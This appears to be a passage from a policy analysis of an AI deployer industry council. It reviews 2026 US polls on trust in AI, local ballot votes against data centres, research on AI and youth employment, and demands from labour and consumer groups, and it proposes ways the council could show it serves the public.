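Most Americans don't trust companies to use AI well, and most want the government to do more about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both views. Gallup (2026) and Bentley University surveyed adults together, and Bentley's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the wording of the trust question. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) covers voters' priorities, and the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a University of Maryland survey on specific proposals.

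| Pollster | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March; 1,397 adults | Are businesses "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI"? | 76% no, 12% yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same survey | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | 74% no, 13% yes |
| Just Capital | 20–27 April; 1,000 adults | Will AI be a net positive for society within five years? | 70% yes |
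| Gallup | 4–11 May; 3,270 adults | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Fox News | 15–18 May; 1,002 registered voters | Should AI rules put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |
| Program for Public Consultation | Published in July; national result | Should new AI have to pass a government test before it makes critical decisions, such as on loans and hiring? | 78% in favour |

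Results on general attitudes to AI depend so heavily on the question that lobbyists for and against AI could each cite polls in their favor. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected the reverse. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% thought AI did more harm than good and 9% thought it did more good. But Gallup also let people answer that the harm and good were equal, and 52% did. Just Capital asked about the future and got much more positive answers than either poll.

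The findings on companies are harder to dismiss. Gallup's 27% was down from 31% a year earlier, and trust among adults under 30 fell from 30% to 20%. Young adults' distrust doesn't seem to come simply from unfamiliarity with AI, since in Quinnipiac's poll they were more likely than older people to say they knew a lot about it. They were also the most likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs.

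The Maryland result matters most to the council, because it concerns deployers' own uses of AI. A test for loan software would apply to a bank's system even if the developer had done everything right. The idea had the support of 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. But respondents didn't have to weigh the cost or delay of such a test, and support might fall if they did.

### The votes against data centres

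On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They chose new limits or requirements in every case except one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Many of the measures weren't outright bans, and some applied only to centres using more than 25 megawatts of power or lasted only 180 days. But Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote.

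These places may not be typical, because people who disliked data centres were more likely to get a measure onto the ballot. But national polls also show opposition. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. In a later Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Republican voters and 85% of Democrats opposed one, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

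Opponents mostly had local worries. In the March poll, 72% of them cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. An organiser in Florida said in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that utility bills and data centres came up in almost every doorstep conversation.

AI may also have affected the congressional elections. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. NBC asked about the two together, so it's unclear how many of those voters were worried about AI itself rather than their electricity bills. In a poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

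Council members have an indirect stake in these votes. If towns block enough data centres, computing may become more expensive, and so may the models that members rent. An offer to pay for the power lines might change many minds in Urbana, but a campaign about AI's benefits for drug discovery probably wouldn't.

### Jobs

JPMorgan's executives have said that AI will reduce some kinds of work. In 2025 Marianne Lake, who runs its consumer bank, told investors she expected 10% fewer staff in operations, according to PYMNTS's *Ford, JPMorgan, Amazon Executives Predict Deep Job Cuts as AI Advances*. In July 2026 Jamie Dimon said the bank had already cut jobs by 30% or 40% in "discrete areas" and offered other jobs to the people affected. Entrepreneur's *Worried AI Will Take Your Job?* also quotes him as saying AI had created a lot of jobs at the bank.

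That same week, Dimon urged people to stop being "breathless" about job losses (Revell, 2026, *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*). He can hold both views consistently, since a bank can shrink one department and expand another. He also said that AI could cause job losses if the change came too fast, and that this needed planning. His reassurance would be easier to judge if the bank published how many people took the new jobs, what those jobs paid and how many people left.

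The research on young workers is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare jobs that AI could affect heavily, such as programming, with jobs it could hardly affect. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after the researchers allowed for problems at particular companies. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

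Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many had used chatbots and said they saved time, but the researchers could rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 1%.

Both findings could be right. Companies that expect to need fewer people may stop hiring graduates long before they cut anyone's pay, and an average across all workers could hide that. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. Neither study covers 2026, when AI could do much more, so the Danish result in particular is only limited reassurance about the future.

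Just Capital cites a more recent Goldman Sachs estimate that AI eliminates roughly 16,000 American jobs a month, with young workers hit hardest. That is about 190,000 a year, which is a small share of all US jobs (a little over 0.1%) but still a serious problem for graduates looking for a first job.

### A better pitch for AI

Bailey wants companies to do better at "surfacing the real benefits" of AI. Mills adds that many businesses, and even some AI chief executives, regret introducing the technology to the public by predicting that it would take everyone's job.

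They may be wrong to see this mainly as a problem of presentation. Many Americans accept that AI is useful. In Just Capital's survey, 59% expected AI to help economic growth and 70% expected it to lead to better products. But 72% thought it benefited shareholders, and only 32% thought it benefited workers. A campaign about what AI can do would mostly tell people what they already believe and wouldn't address who benefits.

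Council members might be more convincing if they promised now to give advance notice of changes to their workforce because of AI. In the same survey, 64% of the public wanted companies to give such notice, while only 27% of executives said their companies gave notice of layoffs. Many of the other companies may have had no layoffs to announce, since only 19% of executives reported significant job cuts. The promise would be easy to keep if Dimon is right that fears about jobs are exaggerated.

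AI developers might welcome the council's help with public opinion, because their reputation is poor. Data for Progress and the advocacy group Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about 85% were concerned about election spending by AI companies and tech executives. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that these voters saw money from the AI industry as more toxic than money from Wall Street executives. Guardrails Action supports strict AI rules, so it had an interest in that result. Still, voters might respond better to an advertisement from John Deere than to one from OpenAI. Nobody has shown that any developer funds the council, but the council hasn't disclosed its funders.

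Promoting AI also conflicts somewhat with warning about it. If a council member found that its AI had treated customers badly, publishing the details would help other deployers avoid the same mistake but undermine the campaign to promote AI.

### What labour and consumer groups want

In spring 2026 a coalition of unions, civil rights groups and consumer organisations wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reports that they want a federal minimum that states can exceed. It also reports that they praise bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better data on jobs. They accuse the Trump administration of "corporate capture", meaning that it serves the technology industry.

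Like the council, these groups think the White House listens too much to AI companies. But many of them would object just as strongly if it listened to employers instead, since their letter is mostly about what employers do with AI.

Consumer groups share deployers' interest in seeing what developers tell the government. The Consumer Federation of America, the National Consumers League and Public Citizen signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A bank and a consumer group could both use that framework to check whether officials were asking the right questions about a model. The June letter against the Great American AI Act, which Demand Progress published, also called the draft's transparency rules for the largest developers worthwhile.

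| Subject | The council or its adviser | Labour and consumer groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs more of a say | Companies that use AI | Workers, and lawmakers who understand labour protections |
| Openness from developers | Tell deployers about incidents | Publish the White House framework; require transparency from the largest developers |
| Sudden shutdowns | They could create new risks for companies | Not among the demands in the spring letter |
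| State AI laws | No reported position | Keep them, with a federal minimum |
| Discrimination and surveillance at work | No reported position | Stronger protection |
| Public distrust of AI | Explain the benefits better | Pass stronger rules |

A business group can put workers on its agenda. The day before the AI Deployer Council launched, the Council for Inclusive Capitalism (2026) announced a year of meetings on how employers could share AI's gains through wages, profit-sharing or employee ownership. It promised guidance and discussion, but no individual company committed to paying anyone more.

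Protecting workers would also be popular. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect the country's workforce as AI develops, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

### What would count as evidence of public benefit

The most useful evidence would be the council asking for something that costs its members money. Companies that want developers to report failures could agree to publish their own serious failures, including unfair rejections by hiring software. They could also accept a duty to pass developers' warnings on to affected customers. A bank warned that its fraud checker was approving forged payments would then have to tell the customers at risk, even if some closed their accounts.

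The council's effect on small companies would also help show whose interests it served. If members heard about faults before other customers did, their smaller competitors would stay exposed for longer. The public would gain too if every business customer heard within a day and losses from known faults fell.

The council could immediately make its motives easier to judge by publishing its full letter, its sources of money and its position on each bill it lobbies on. If it then opposed a state's rules on hiring software, for example, unions and job applicants could at least see the argument and answer it. Better poll numbers for AI or more meetings between council members and officials wouldn't be good evidence that the council serves the public. An advertising campaign could improve the poll numbers without making anyone safer.
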